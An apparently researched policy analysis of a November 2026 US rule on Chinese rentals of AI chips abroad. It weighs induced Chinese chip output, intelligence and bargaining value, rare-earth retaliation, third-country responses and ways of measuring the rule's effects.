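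The trade study is therefore the best evidence that controls could induce a lot of extra output, but it concerns a different policy. The earlier controls threatened the factories' own supplies, so the factories rushed to buy what they might lose. A ban on renting chips in Malaysia wouldn't threaten SMIC's supplies. It would affect SMIC only through orders from Chinese chip designers, who already had trouble filling their existing orders. Extra machines for printing processors also wouldn't help much while memory is scarcer.

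### Chinese investment abroad

Chinese companies can also respond to a control by moving abroad. *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI* (Liu and Lu, 2026) compares industries hit by foreign export controls on China with industries that were never hit. Where Chinese companies already had investments, the value of new investment rose by about 120%. This estimate rests on only 229 combinations of country and industry, and its margin of error runs from about 30% to 270%. Across all countries, controls did not make Chinese companies more likely to enter an industry abroad for the first time.

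In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the chance that Chinese companies would invest in an affected industry rose by 78%, from about 4% to 7%. It rose by 62% in a group of five countries that trade heavily with both China and the West, such as Vietnam and Mexico. The affected industries in host countries then imported more key components from China but did not export more to the United States. This suggests that Chinese companies were moving production, not just relabelling goods to avoid tariffs.

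The comparison industries are a weak point because governments mostly restrict strategic industries, which Beijing also encourages to expand. The database records projects when companies announce them, and companies don't always build what they announce.

For rented chips, the study is better evidence about replacement than about induced output. A Chinese company that can't rent chips in Johor might want its own data centre there, but BIS has required a licence for that since 2023. The companies in the study could move to a country where the control did not apply. A developer that needs Nvidia chips has fewer places to go, though it can still use data centres in the United States. The study also suggests that some of the factories built in response to controls will be outside China, where Washington has more influence over the host government.

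### Copies of language-model code

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied AI developers directly, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers publish code in collections called repositories. It counted forks, which are copies of a repository that people make in their own accounts, in the weeks around four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024. Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the series it associates with China, and by 0.012 in the American series.

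The 0.143 figure is one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks, which is a small change despite the twelve-to-one ratio. A fork also takes one click, and many people never use the code they copy.

The larger problem is that the study counts any fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and any later one as American. If these times are the UTC timestamps in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series covers three quarters of the day, including the whole working day in India, most of the working day in Europe and the morning in New York. A rise in interest in AI anywhere outside the Americas would then look like a rise in China.

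Other events in the same weeks could also have affected the results. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after the last of the four decisions, and many people would have copied language-model code that month whatever the US government had done. One of the four decisions was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. The study describes its results as associations, and they don't support a stronger claim.

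The study also finds that the number of Chinese papers on saving computing power rose relative to the number of American ones after October 2022. This fits the idea that scarcity leads engineers to work on efficiency. But the study compares the number of papers, not the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency, so part of the increase may reflect the overall growth of Chinese AI research. Even a real shift towards efficient models would not be induced output, because it adds no chips.

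### Why a cut-off for the whole country is harder to study

All these methods need companies or products that the control did not cover, for comparison. The November rule applies to every Chinese company that wants to rent a large number of advanced chips abroad, so it leaves no similar group of Chinese AI developers to compare them with. Uncontrolled products to compare with are also getting scarcer. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper on the US Census Bureau's website, finds that the share of American exports under export controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

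A comparison between companies also can't measure the national effect. If ByteDance loses its rented chips and outbids a smaller company for Huawei's Ascend chips, a study of the two would find that the loss led ByteDance to buy more Chinese chips, even though the total bought across China had not changed.

Advanced chips are also harder to copy than most of the goods in these studies. Some of the 59 product categories of 2007 were ordinary industrial goods that a competent manufacturer could plausibly learn to make in a few years. An AI chip depends on several difficult industries at once, and more research in one of them doesn't produce more chips while another limits production.

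### The likely sign and size of induced output

Induced output is more likely to be positive than negative. Chinese companies that lost access to foreign goods did more research and shifted their orders towards other Chinese companies, and their suppliers filed more related patents. Induced output could still be negative, mainly because the chipmakers' customers may shrink, but that would matter only once supply catches up with demand.

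A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose a cut-off made Chinese chipmakers raise their R&D spending by 49%, as the importers did after 2007. This is generous, because the suppliers in that study showed no significant increase and Chinese chipmakers have had strong reasons to spend on research for years. Economists who compare companies' research with their production usually find that 10% more accumulated research goes with about 1% more output, an elasticity of 0.1. Once the higher spending had fully built up, output would rise by

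$$1.49^{0.1} - 1 \approx 4\%.$$

Domestic chips supply a third of China's computing power, so this would raise the total by 1.4%. An elasticity of 0.25, near the top of the usual range, gives 10% more output and would raise the total by 3.5%. If domestic chips grew to two thirds of the total, the same elasticity would raise it by 7%. None of these gains would close the gap in the crossover example, which was 18%, or 9% if the November rule leaks as much as assumed earlier.

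The long-term story depends on much more than this. In the example where denial raises domestic growth from 60% to 70% a year, Chinese factories make 35% more chips after five years than they otherwise would. To produce that increase, their accumulated research would have to be more than three times as large as it would otherwise be at an elasticity of 0.25, and about twenty times as large at 0.1.

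These elasticities come from ordinary companies, and a young industry could respond more strongly. Long-term orders might persuade CXMT to build memory lines sooner, and developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips might improve Huawei's software. The surge in imports of chipmaking machines shows that Chinese factories can invest very quickly when foreign suppliers will sell to them. A sensible working range for the extra output induced by a cut-off is therefore 0% to 15% of domestic production after five years, with a central estimate of about 5%. This range is a judgement, because no study measures the effect directly.

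With domestic chips at a third to a half of the total, the middle value adds about 2% to Chinese computing power and the high value adds 5% to 7.5%. A crossover within five years therefore looks unlikely unless Chinese companies find other sources for most of what they lose. The studies are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the 2007 study follows companies for only six years after the rule, and building a complete supply chain for AI chips may take longer.

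## Valuing what continued access gives the United States

A cut-off that slows Chinese AI could still be a mistake for the United States. While Chinese companies rent American chips, American agencies may be able to watch some of their work, Washington can threaten to end the rentals, and American companies earn rental income. Ending the rentals would sacrifice some of this intelligence, leverage and income, and may also lead China to retaliate or third countries to buy Chinese chips. These effects are harder to measure than computing power, and several of them depend on who runs the data centre.

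### What a cloud provider can see

Every provider knows which account pays for its chips, how many chips the customer has reserved and how heavily they are used. If a customer ran 10,000 H100s at full load for 60 days, these records alone would show 14.4 million chip-hours, about five times what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. An intelligence analyst with that figure could tell that a company was training an unusually large model months before its release.

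The customer's code, data and model weights would reveal more. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, but they are technically able to. A careful customer can make monitoring much harder by renting whole servers, encrypting the disks and keeping the keys. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can also encrypt the data they are processing. These measures hide the weights, but the cloud company can still see how many chips the customer is renting.

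Much of what a provider might find also becomes public eventually. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models, so a spy who copied those weights from a server would get them only a few months early. Unreleased models, records of failed experiments and the names of the developers' customers would be more valuable. The Chinese military has little reason to put its work in a foreign data centre, so American agencies would mostly learn how fast commercial developers are advancing.

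### Which rentals US surveillance law reaches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States without a separate warrant for each target. It was designed for targets like an engineer in Hangzhou who uses a server in Virginia. If the same engineer rented chips from a Malaysian company instead, US agencies would have to hack the company, recruit someone inside it or ask the Malaysian government for help.

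The operator's nationality can therefore matter as much as the data centre's location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American-operated share of investment was 56%. The paper notes that both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it.

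These figures are a poor guide to how much of the compute rented by Chinese customers the US government can reach. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include planned projects, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. The data also cover data centres for every kind of customer. Of the 25,300 chips in the four Chinese rentals with known chip counts, at least 23,000 are rented from a Japanese or a British provider. By contrast, Oracle, a US company, runs ByteDance's cluster in Johor.

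Chinese companies presumably know all this, and Tan guesses that this is why they prefer to rent in third countries. If Tan is right, the work they do in American data centres is the work they least mind the US government seeing, and agencies that judged Chinese AI by it would be misled.

The intelligence argument against the November 2026 rule is therefore weak, because the rule restricts rentals outside the United States, many of them from foreign operators. If it pushes some customers to data centres in Virginia, American agencies may see more than they did before. Foreign data centres also have to identify their Chinese users when they apply for a licence, which they didn't have to do when the rentals were unregulated. The argument is much stronger against using the Remote Access Security Act to close American data centres to Chinese customers, because those customers would move to chips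 inside China, where American agencies have the least access.

Outsiders can't put a value on any of this. The people who know what the agencies collect can't publish it, and even they would have to guess how much they could learn in other ways, such as from research papers, published models or intercepted messages. The National Security Council helped to write the November rule, which suggests that the agencies did not object strongly. But they may have lost the argument, or may have been collecting little from these data centres. Tan calls the value an open question and thinks Congress should look into it before closing off access. Members of the intelligence committees are better placed to do that than anyone else outside the executive branch.

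### A threat that Washington can use quickly, but only once

The US government has a kind of control over rented chips that it loses once chips are sold. An H200 sold to a buyer in Beijing will keep working whatever BIS decides, but a cloud provider can close an account in a day. Tan sees some logic in allowing rentals because the government could cut them off quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, although it could do so "only once".

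"Only once" is a slight exaggeration, because BIS could restore access by granting licences. But Chinese companies that had suddenly lost access to US chips would be slow to depend on them again, and by then they would have rewritten some of their software for Huawei's chips. Banks would also hesitate to finance data centres for those companies.

The cut-off may not be so quick either, because the November rule has a 90-day grace period and BIS has weaker legal grounds for stopping existing services. Washington could most easily give orders to American operators, and Richardson and colleagues suggest using such orders to control chips already abroad. If Washington wants a threat it can carry out in a week, it needs the legal authority beforehand. Tan points out that the Remote Access Security Act could provide leverage even if BIS never used it.

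A simple example shows what the United States could gain by waiting. Suppose there are two periods of two years each, and a crisis begins at the start of the second with probability *p*. In ordinary times, removing 1% of Chinese computing power for one period is worth one point to the United States, after subtracting costs such as lost revenue. In a crisis, it is worth *k* points. As in the crossover example, Chinese companies rent 30% of their computing power and can replace 40% of that at once, so a sudden cut-off removes 18% of the total. After two years they have replaced 70% of the rented power, and the loss falls to 9% of the total.

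A cut-off now is worth 18 points in the first period. In the second it is worth 9 points if there is no crisis and 9*k* if there is one. A cut-off held back for a crisis is worth 18*k* points if the crisis comes and nothing otherwise. Holding back is better on average if

$$18pk > 18 + 9(1-p) + 9pk, \quad \text{or} \quad k > \frac{18 + 9(1-p)}{9p}.$$

If the chance of a crisis is 20%, waiting is justified only if *k* is more than 14, meaning that Chinese computing power would matter more than 14 times as much in a crisis as in ordinary times. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this threshold.

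| What changes | Threshold for *k* if *p* is 20% | Threshold for *k* if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 5 |
| Companies would rent 45% in the second period | 11 | 4 |
| Companies can replace 60% at once in the second period, and 80% after two years | 19 | 7 |
| Faster AI progress makes computing power worth twice as much in the second period | 9 | 3 |
| Faster AI progress makes computing power worth twice as much in the first period | 24 | 9 |

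The case for waiting gets stronger as Chinese companies rent more chips, because a later cut-off would then take more away from them, and weaker as they become more self-reliant. Faster AI progress can favour either waiting or acting now, depending on when developers train the most important models. If that is still several years off, the United States does better to save the threat of a cut-off until then. If it will happen in the next two years, saving the threat achieves little, because Chinese companies will keep the weights of everything they train on rented chips in the meantime.

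A *k* of 14 seems too high for a military crisis. In a war over Taiwan that lasted a few months, the Chinese army could keep using existing models, which take few chips to run. The number is more plausible if the crisis is about AI itself, for example if China were a few months from training a model that could find and exploit flaws in almost any software. It would then matter a great deal whether Chinese developers lost 18% or 9% of their computing power. But the United States would have to know about the training run in time, which depends on the intelligence discussed above.

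A government can also trade a threat for something it wants instead of carrying it out, and the example gives that option no value. A restriction already in force can be traded too. Washington did this in 2025, when BIS suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries after six weeks, as part of the truce that also secured access to Chinese rare earths. A control therefore keeps some bargaining value after it is imposed, provided the government offers to lift it before the other side has adapted.

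Continued renting also weakens the US threat to withhold chip sales, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions in return for licensed H200s if Chinese companies can use better chips in Malaysia. Tan reports that supporters of cloud controls expect them to make conditional chip sales a stronger bargaining tool, especially for chips slightly better than China's own. This seems right as long as Beijing wants the chips, but its refusal to let companies buy H200s in early 2026 suggests that it may not want them enough to make large concessions.

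### Whether a visible threat still works

Chinese companies have had warning of a possible cut-off since the House first voted on remote access in 2024. If preparing for it raised the share of lost computing power that they could replace immediately from 40% to 55%, a sudden cut-off would remove 13.5% of Chinese computing power instead of 18%. The threshold for *k* in the first row of the table would double, from 14 to 28. If companies prepared so well that a sudden cut-off hurt them no more than one imposed long ago, waiting would have no advantage.

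The counterargument is that access gives Chinese companies less reason to prepare for losing it. Domestic chips are worse and harder to program, so a manager who can rent Blackwells this year will be tempted to put off switching to Huawei chips until next year. Even after the House vote, Chinese companies signed rental contracts for five to seven years, which they probably would not have done if they had expected to lose access soon.

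But large companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad while designing or buying Chinese ones, as Alibaba and ByteDance did. So continued access probably slows preparation for a cutoff without stopping it. The effect is probably largest for smaller developers such as Moonshot, which don't own a chip designer and have less money to spend on alternatives. The threat of a cutoff was already losing value before November 2026, though nobody has measured how fast.

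### What American companies earn, and what they may lose

No one seems to have published what American companies earn from renting chips to Chinese customers, but earlier figures allow a rough upper limit for Nvidia. IFP expected Chinese companies' rented compute to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027. That increase of 1.8 million equals about 720,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost about $29 billion at $40,000 each. If the November rule removes half of these added rentals, Nvidia would lose perhaps $14 billion in sales. The whole increase is about 8% of Nvidia's 2026 output, measured in computing power.

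The real loss could be close to zero for now. If Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can sell the chips meant for ByteDance's cloud provider to another buyer at about the same price. That would change if the AI boom slowed and Nvidia had to look for customers. American companies that lost Chinese customers to earlier controls did not find enough new ones within three years, but few of them were selling anything as scarce as Nvidia's chips.

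American cloud companies earn only part of this money. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract works out at $80,000 per chip. If each chip cost about $40,000, roughly half of the money would go to Nvidia, and most of the rest would stay with the Japanese provider and its suppliers. Oracle keeps more when it rents out its own cluster. Tan puts American cloud giants' investments in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. These companies could replace Chinese customers, but that might take time because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

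American companies that develop models have the opposite interest. Supporters of cloud controls argue that American chips help Chinese developers catch up sooner and more cheaply, and then take customers from American companies that spent billions developing their models. Moonshot reportedly trained its models on chips in Thailand, which is some evidence for this argument. But distillation and good engineering also helped Chinese developers, and nobody has estimated how many sales OpenAI or Anthropic lost because of rented chips in particular.

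Nvidia argues that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. This is partly true of Nvidia's software, at least for training, but developers who depend on Nvidia can still compete with OpenAI. Access therefore moves some income from American AI developers to American suppliers such as Nvidia, so Nvidia's revenue is not a good measure of what the United States gains from access.

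Another commercial argument is that cloud access is easier to police than chip sales. Marc Seal, who runs the AI company Sortium, argued in DC Journal that providers in countries outside the controls can verify users, keep logs and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. He also wrote that there was "no evidence that something has gone wrong", which is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites. A provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, but only if it knows who the customer is and is willing to lose the income.

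### Retaliation with rare earths

China's best means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and Tan puts China's share of magnet manufacturing at 93%.

In April 2025 Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). In October Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. For the first time it also claimed authority over products made abroad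 with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

China's October controls came days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, and Tan cites them as a warning of how China might respond to cloud controls. But Tan adds that they were partly a response to heavy American tariffs, and no one can say how large the response to the BIS rule alone would have been. The number of licence applications a rule requires doesn't predict the size of the response. BIS estimated that suspending the extension for a year would save companies only 245 applications, yet the extension helped provoke controls on materials used by whole industries.

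In the truce that followed, China paused the October controls for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, a week before BIS announced its rule on rentals, China extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027.

China had retaliated twice during the truce, each time more mildly and without bringing back the October controls. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its list of firms with military ties. Beijing then banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and stopped its government agencies from buying from 46 American companies. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes the export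 ban as largely symbolic. In August, after further American restrictions, China tightened export controls on drones and their parts, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

The day after BIS announced the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary steps (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither ministry said what it would do. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit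 Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on rare earths or technology.

On 24 November China made a concession instead. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry extended another pause until 27 January, this one on a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. A researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the extension a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), which also notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users is still in force. China doesn't appear to have taken any measure aimed specifically at the rule by early December.

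Three quiet weeks are weak evidence that China has accepted the rule. Both pauses run out in January, before the February deadline for existing data centres to get licences. Beijing can wait to see how many licences BIS grants, and can offer to renew the pauses in exchange for more licences. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said in Ganglani's Fortune article that the two governments might negotiate right up to the January deadline.

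Only the added risk of retaliation should count against the rule. To use invented numbers, if there was already a 20% chance that China would bring back its October controls, and the rule raised that to 30%, then a tenth of the damage from those controls should count against it. China's behaviour in 2026 suggests the increase would be small, because it responded to limited US measures with limited measures of its own. But the rule on rentals hurts more important companies than the Pentagon's list did, so China could respond more harshly this time.

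The danger should also shrink as the United States finds other suppliers. The US government has invested in USA Rare Earth and in MP Materials, which runs the country's only active rare earth mine. If American companies can replace Chinese magnets faster than Chinese companies can replace rented Nvidia chips, a cut-off will do less harm to the United States over time, which is a reason to wait. If Chinese companies are faster, waiting makes the American position worse. It isn't obvious which country will be first, because mines, refineries and memory factories all take years to build.

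### Whether third countries will buy Chinese chips

The governments most affected by the rule have so far gone along with it. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, and Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). A few days later, the Malaysian government was preparing an advisory for data centres about companies on US blacklists (Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Singapore first responded that it was studying the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

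They have complied despite considerable costs. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia's data centre and cloud investments in the first nine months of 2026 were 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion), and that projects dependent on Chinese AI customers may be at risk. Shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

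Critics of cloud controls expect these countries to turn to China eventually. According to Tan, having to check who their users are raises providers' costs and loses them customers, so some may decide that Chinese chips are less trouble. Seal predicts that Huawei will take over Southeast Asia's cloud industry, along with its software and technical standards, but gives no data. There seems to be no public example yet of a country moving its data centres from American to Chinese chips because of the controls.

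Chinese companies don't have the chips to make this happen soon. A middle forecast for Huawei's 2027 output is 1 million H100 equivalents. If Huawei exported all of them, they would replace only about a third of the 2.8 million that IFP expected Chinese companies alone to be renting abroad by the end of that year. Exporting them would also leave customers in China short of computing power. Beijing might accept that for a few showcase projects to win influence in Malaysia.

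The choice also depends on a data centre's tenants. An operator with mostly American, Japanese or local customers will want to keep its Nvidia chips, and the easiest way to do that is to turn Chinese customers away. An operator that built its data centre for ByteDance has more reason to consider Huawei's Ascend chips, because ByteDance can use them in Malaysia without an American licence for them. But ByteDance may prefer to use its scarce Ascends in China.

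The risk is greater in the 2030s, if Chinese factories can then make enough chips to export. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's market for shared data centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Data centre operators replace their chips every few years, so one that buys Nvidia chips in 2027 could switch to Huawei's in 2032. American companies start from a strong position. American operators account for 48% of the investment in Richardson and colleagues' data, compared with 5% for Chinese operators, though the data probably undercount Chinese companies.

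A country that resents American rules can keep buying Nvidia chips but have a local company run them instead of Microsoft or Oracle, so it doesn't have to choose China. Nvidia would lose nothing, and BIS could still attach conditions to new chips. But American agencies could no longer demand the data from an American operator, and Washington would find it harder to have a customer cut off at short notice.

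## Research questions that would settle the direction, and how to answer each

Research on rented chips is worth paying for only if the answer could change what Washington does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a cut-off gains the United States 10 points and a 40% chance that it costs 8, while permitting rentals is worth 0. With these invented numbers, cutting off is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$$

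points on average. A government that knew in advance which case it faced would cut off access only in the good case, and would average 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 3.2 points, slightly more than the cut-off itself.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose one gets the right answer 80% of the time. The government then cuts off access correctly in 48% of cases (80% of 60%) and wrongly in 8% (20% of 40%), and averages

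$$0.48 \times 10 - 0.08 \times 8 \approx 4.2$$

points. The study is worth about 1.4. At 70% accuracy it is worth 0.4, and below about 65% it is worth nothing, because cutting off would still be the better bet even after a result against it. Weak studies can add up, though. Three independent ones that are each right 70% of the time are worth 1.2 together if the government follows the majority. Late answers are worth less: perfect knowledge that arrives after half of the gains and losses have already happened is worth 1.6.

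### The unknowns that could reverse the answer

The middle estimates so far are that China would have rented 30% of its computing power abroad, that the November rule stops half of those rentals, that companies replace 40% of what they lose, and that extra domestic output adds 2% to China's total after five years. On these estimates, China would have 7% less computing power in the fifth year than without the rule. The table changes one estimate at a time. The ranges in its second and third rows are guesses.

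| What changes | Range | Effect on Chinese computing power in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | −7% |
| Share of foreign rentals that the rule stops | 25% to 75% | −2.5% to −11.5% |
| Share of the loss that companies replace | 20% to 80% | −10% to −1% |
| Extra domestic output, as a share of China's total | 0% to 7.5% | −9% to −1.5% |
| Share of computing power that China would have rented | 20% to 40% | −4% to −10% |

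If companies replaced 80% of the loss and extra domestic output reached 7.5%, China would end up 4.5% ahead. No single change makes the effect positive, so researchers should measure replacement and domestic orders at the same companies. A company that finds other Nvidia chips has little reason to order from Huawei.

Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 also show why it matters how much controls speed up Chinese chip production. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, the United States has five times as much computing power as China if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and three times as much if it grows quickly. If Washington firmly restricts rentals, smuggling and H200 sales, the United States has 17 times as much with slow growth and five times as much with fast growth. Strict controls therefore leave China further behind at either rate of growth.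 They would fail to widen the lead only if they caused the whole difference between slow and fast growth, in which case the lead would be fivefold under both policies. The November rule would take less computing power away from China than Rhodium's strict scenario, which covers much more than rentals, so a smaller increase in Chinese chip production would be enough to make the rule backfire.

### The November rule as a natural experiment

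In a natural experiment, an outside event affects some companies or places more than others, and researchers compare the more affected with the less affected. The November rule affects developers that rented heavily abroad more than those that didn't. It is stricter for five countries than for the rest, and it applies only to contracts above 12 million TPP. Each of these differences allows a comparison, but companies expected the rule and other policies changed in the same months.

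| Date | Event | How it could mislead a study |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The House first votes to control remote access | Companies order Chinese chips before the rule exists |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider H200 sales to China case by case | Companies plan to buy chips instead of renting them |
| May 2026 | BIS restates its limits on Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Some subsidiaries rent because they can't buy |
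| August 2026 | News breaks of a BIS review of foreign rentals | Renters move or hide their contracts |
| Early November 2026 | Chinese companies rush to reserve capacity | Rentals look higher than normal |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China | Demand for Chinese chips rises for another reason |
| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities join the Entity List | Rentals in the region fall for another reason |
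| 10 January 2027 | The pause on Entity List rules for subsidiaries runs out | Some Chinese companies may lose other American goods |
| Early 2027 | Huawei and Alibaba bring out new chips | Orders rise whatever BIS does |

The May guidance is probably the least troublesome of these. Lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). The January date is harder to deal with. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the pause from 9 November to 10 January, in the middle of the 90 days that existing data centres have to get licences.

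The August review is the latest sensible cut-off for measuring how much each company relied on renting, and figures from 2025 would be safer. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two lists that BIS enforcement staff were compiling, one of countries with black markets in Nvidia chips and one of countries where Chinese companies rented them legally. A company that moved its work back to China in September because of this news would appear in November data to rent little, even if it had rented heavily before.

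An event study can show whether companies reacted early. It estimates the difference between heavy and light renters in every quarter, relative to a reference quarter, rather than comparing a single period before with a single period after. Liu and colleagues did this by year for the 2007 controls, with 2006 as the reference. If heavy renters' orders for Huawei chips started to grow faster than light renters' orders in early 2026, most of the increase is due to the threat of a cut-off.

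The rule's limits on foreign chip factories could also distort a study's results. If Chinese designers give more work to SMIC in 2027, part of the reason may be that they have lost access to factories abroad, which is unrelated to rented chips.

Someone needs to record who rented what before 17 February, because operators may rewrite contracts or replace tenants to meet the deadline. Banks hold some of this information. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's largest banks have begun a broad review of their data centre clients, according to Faisal. Another source is the public comments on the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is collecting under the number BIS-2026-0628. A company that submits confidential business information must also supply a public version. Companies that want BIS to soften the rule have a reason to exaggerate their losses, so researchers should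 check these comments against later accounts.

### How much computing power Chinese companies end up without

If the short-term story is right, Chinese companies will still be missing most of the computing power they lost a year after the February deadline, because good chips are scarce. If the long-term story is right, they will replace a growing share of it with Chinese chips. They might instead replace most of it with Nvidia chips from other sources, and then the rule would do little to slow Chinese AI or help Huawei.

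A study could compare the rented chips that each of the ten or so largest renters gave up with the chips it gained, every quarter from February 2027 to February 2028. The gains would include licensed imports, smuggled chips, rentals in the United States, small foreign contracts, and Chinese chips beyond what the company had already planned to buy. The study should leave out chips that one Chinese company took over from another, since they add nothing to the national total.

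Licensed imports alone could change the result. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. The November rule, with the leaks assumed earlier, removes about 970,000 H100 equivalents in 2027. If Nvidia resumed sales and Beijing allowed the purchases, H200s could replace nearly all the computing power the rule removes. Nvidia's sales reports and BIS licences would quickly show whether this was happening.

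Researchers can look for smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap averages about $130 million a month. If smugglers replaced a tenth of the computing power that the rule removes, they would need about 39,000 Blackwell chips. At $40,000 each, spread over a year, these would be worth another $130 million a month. If they all came through Malaysia, the gap would double, which is a large enough change to notice. But smugglers can change routes or mislabel the servers, so a stable gap with Malaysia wouldn't prove that smuggling had stayed the same.

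The chips themselves could provide better evidence. Tang and Tran describe Nvidia software that can tell which country a chip is in, though for now it seems to work only on Blackwell chips. It is accurate to within a few hundred miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not Johor from Singapore. Smugglers would presumably switch the software off, so chips that stop reporting their location would matter as much as chips that report from Shenzhen.

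If less than half of the lost cloud computing power has been replaced by February 2028, that would favour the short-term story. The remaining gap would be at least 7.5% of Chinese computing power, as much as the highest estimate of extra domestic output after five years. If more has been replaced, and a large share of the replacement comes from additional Chinese chips, that would be the best evidence yet for the long-term story. The first useful figures could be ready in the second half of 2027.

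### Contracts just below the threshold

Some customers will try to keep renting by signing contracts too small to need a licence. Economists call this bunching and look for it in tax records, where people tend to report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate starts.

For B200s, the bunching should appear at 288 chips, because four racks are the most that fit under the threshold. For H100s, which usually come in servers of eight, it should appear at 94 servers, or 752 chips. If many Chinese customers started signing contracts of exactly these sizes and other customers didn't, that would be hard to explain except as an effort to stay under the threshold.

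Here is an example with invented numbers. In the year before the rule, Chinese customers signed 5 contracts for 288 B200s each. In the year after, they signed 45 of these, and ten larger contracts for 20,000 chips in total disappeared. The 40 extra small contracts cover 11,520 chips, so customers kept about 58% of the chips they would otherwise have lost.

A start-up could escape the rule by splitting its rental into small contracts more easily than Tencent could. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were all B200s, it could keep them with eight small contracts. Tencent would need 53 such contracts to replace the 15,000 B200s it agreed to rent from a Japanese provider. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought that if a customer could split a task across about ten clusters, the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it.

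Heavy bunching would count against both stories. It would mean that Chinese companies had kept more computing power than the short-term story assumes, and that they would rather go to a lot of trouble to get Nvidia chips than buy Huawei's.

The data will be hard to get because providers don't have to apply to serve Chinese customers under contracts below the threshold. BIS should see more in the five countries where most chip imports need a licence whoever the customer is. Loan files would help elsewhere. Four racks may also be a convenient order for any customer, so researchers need to compare Chinese customers with others before and after November. BIS could still change the threshold after comments close in January. If it did, and the bunching moved to the new limit, the threshold would almost certainly be the cause. There should be enough new contracts to test this by the autumn of 2027.

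### The five countries and the two that BIS left out

BIS seems to have considered more countries than the five it chose. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, listed those five plus Norway and South Africa a week before the rule took effect. Countries that BIS considered and dropped are a better comparison than countries it never considered, just as the dropped product categories were for the 2007 controls.

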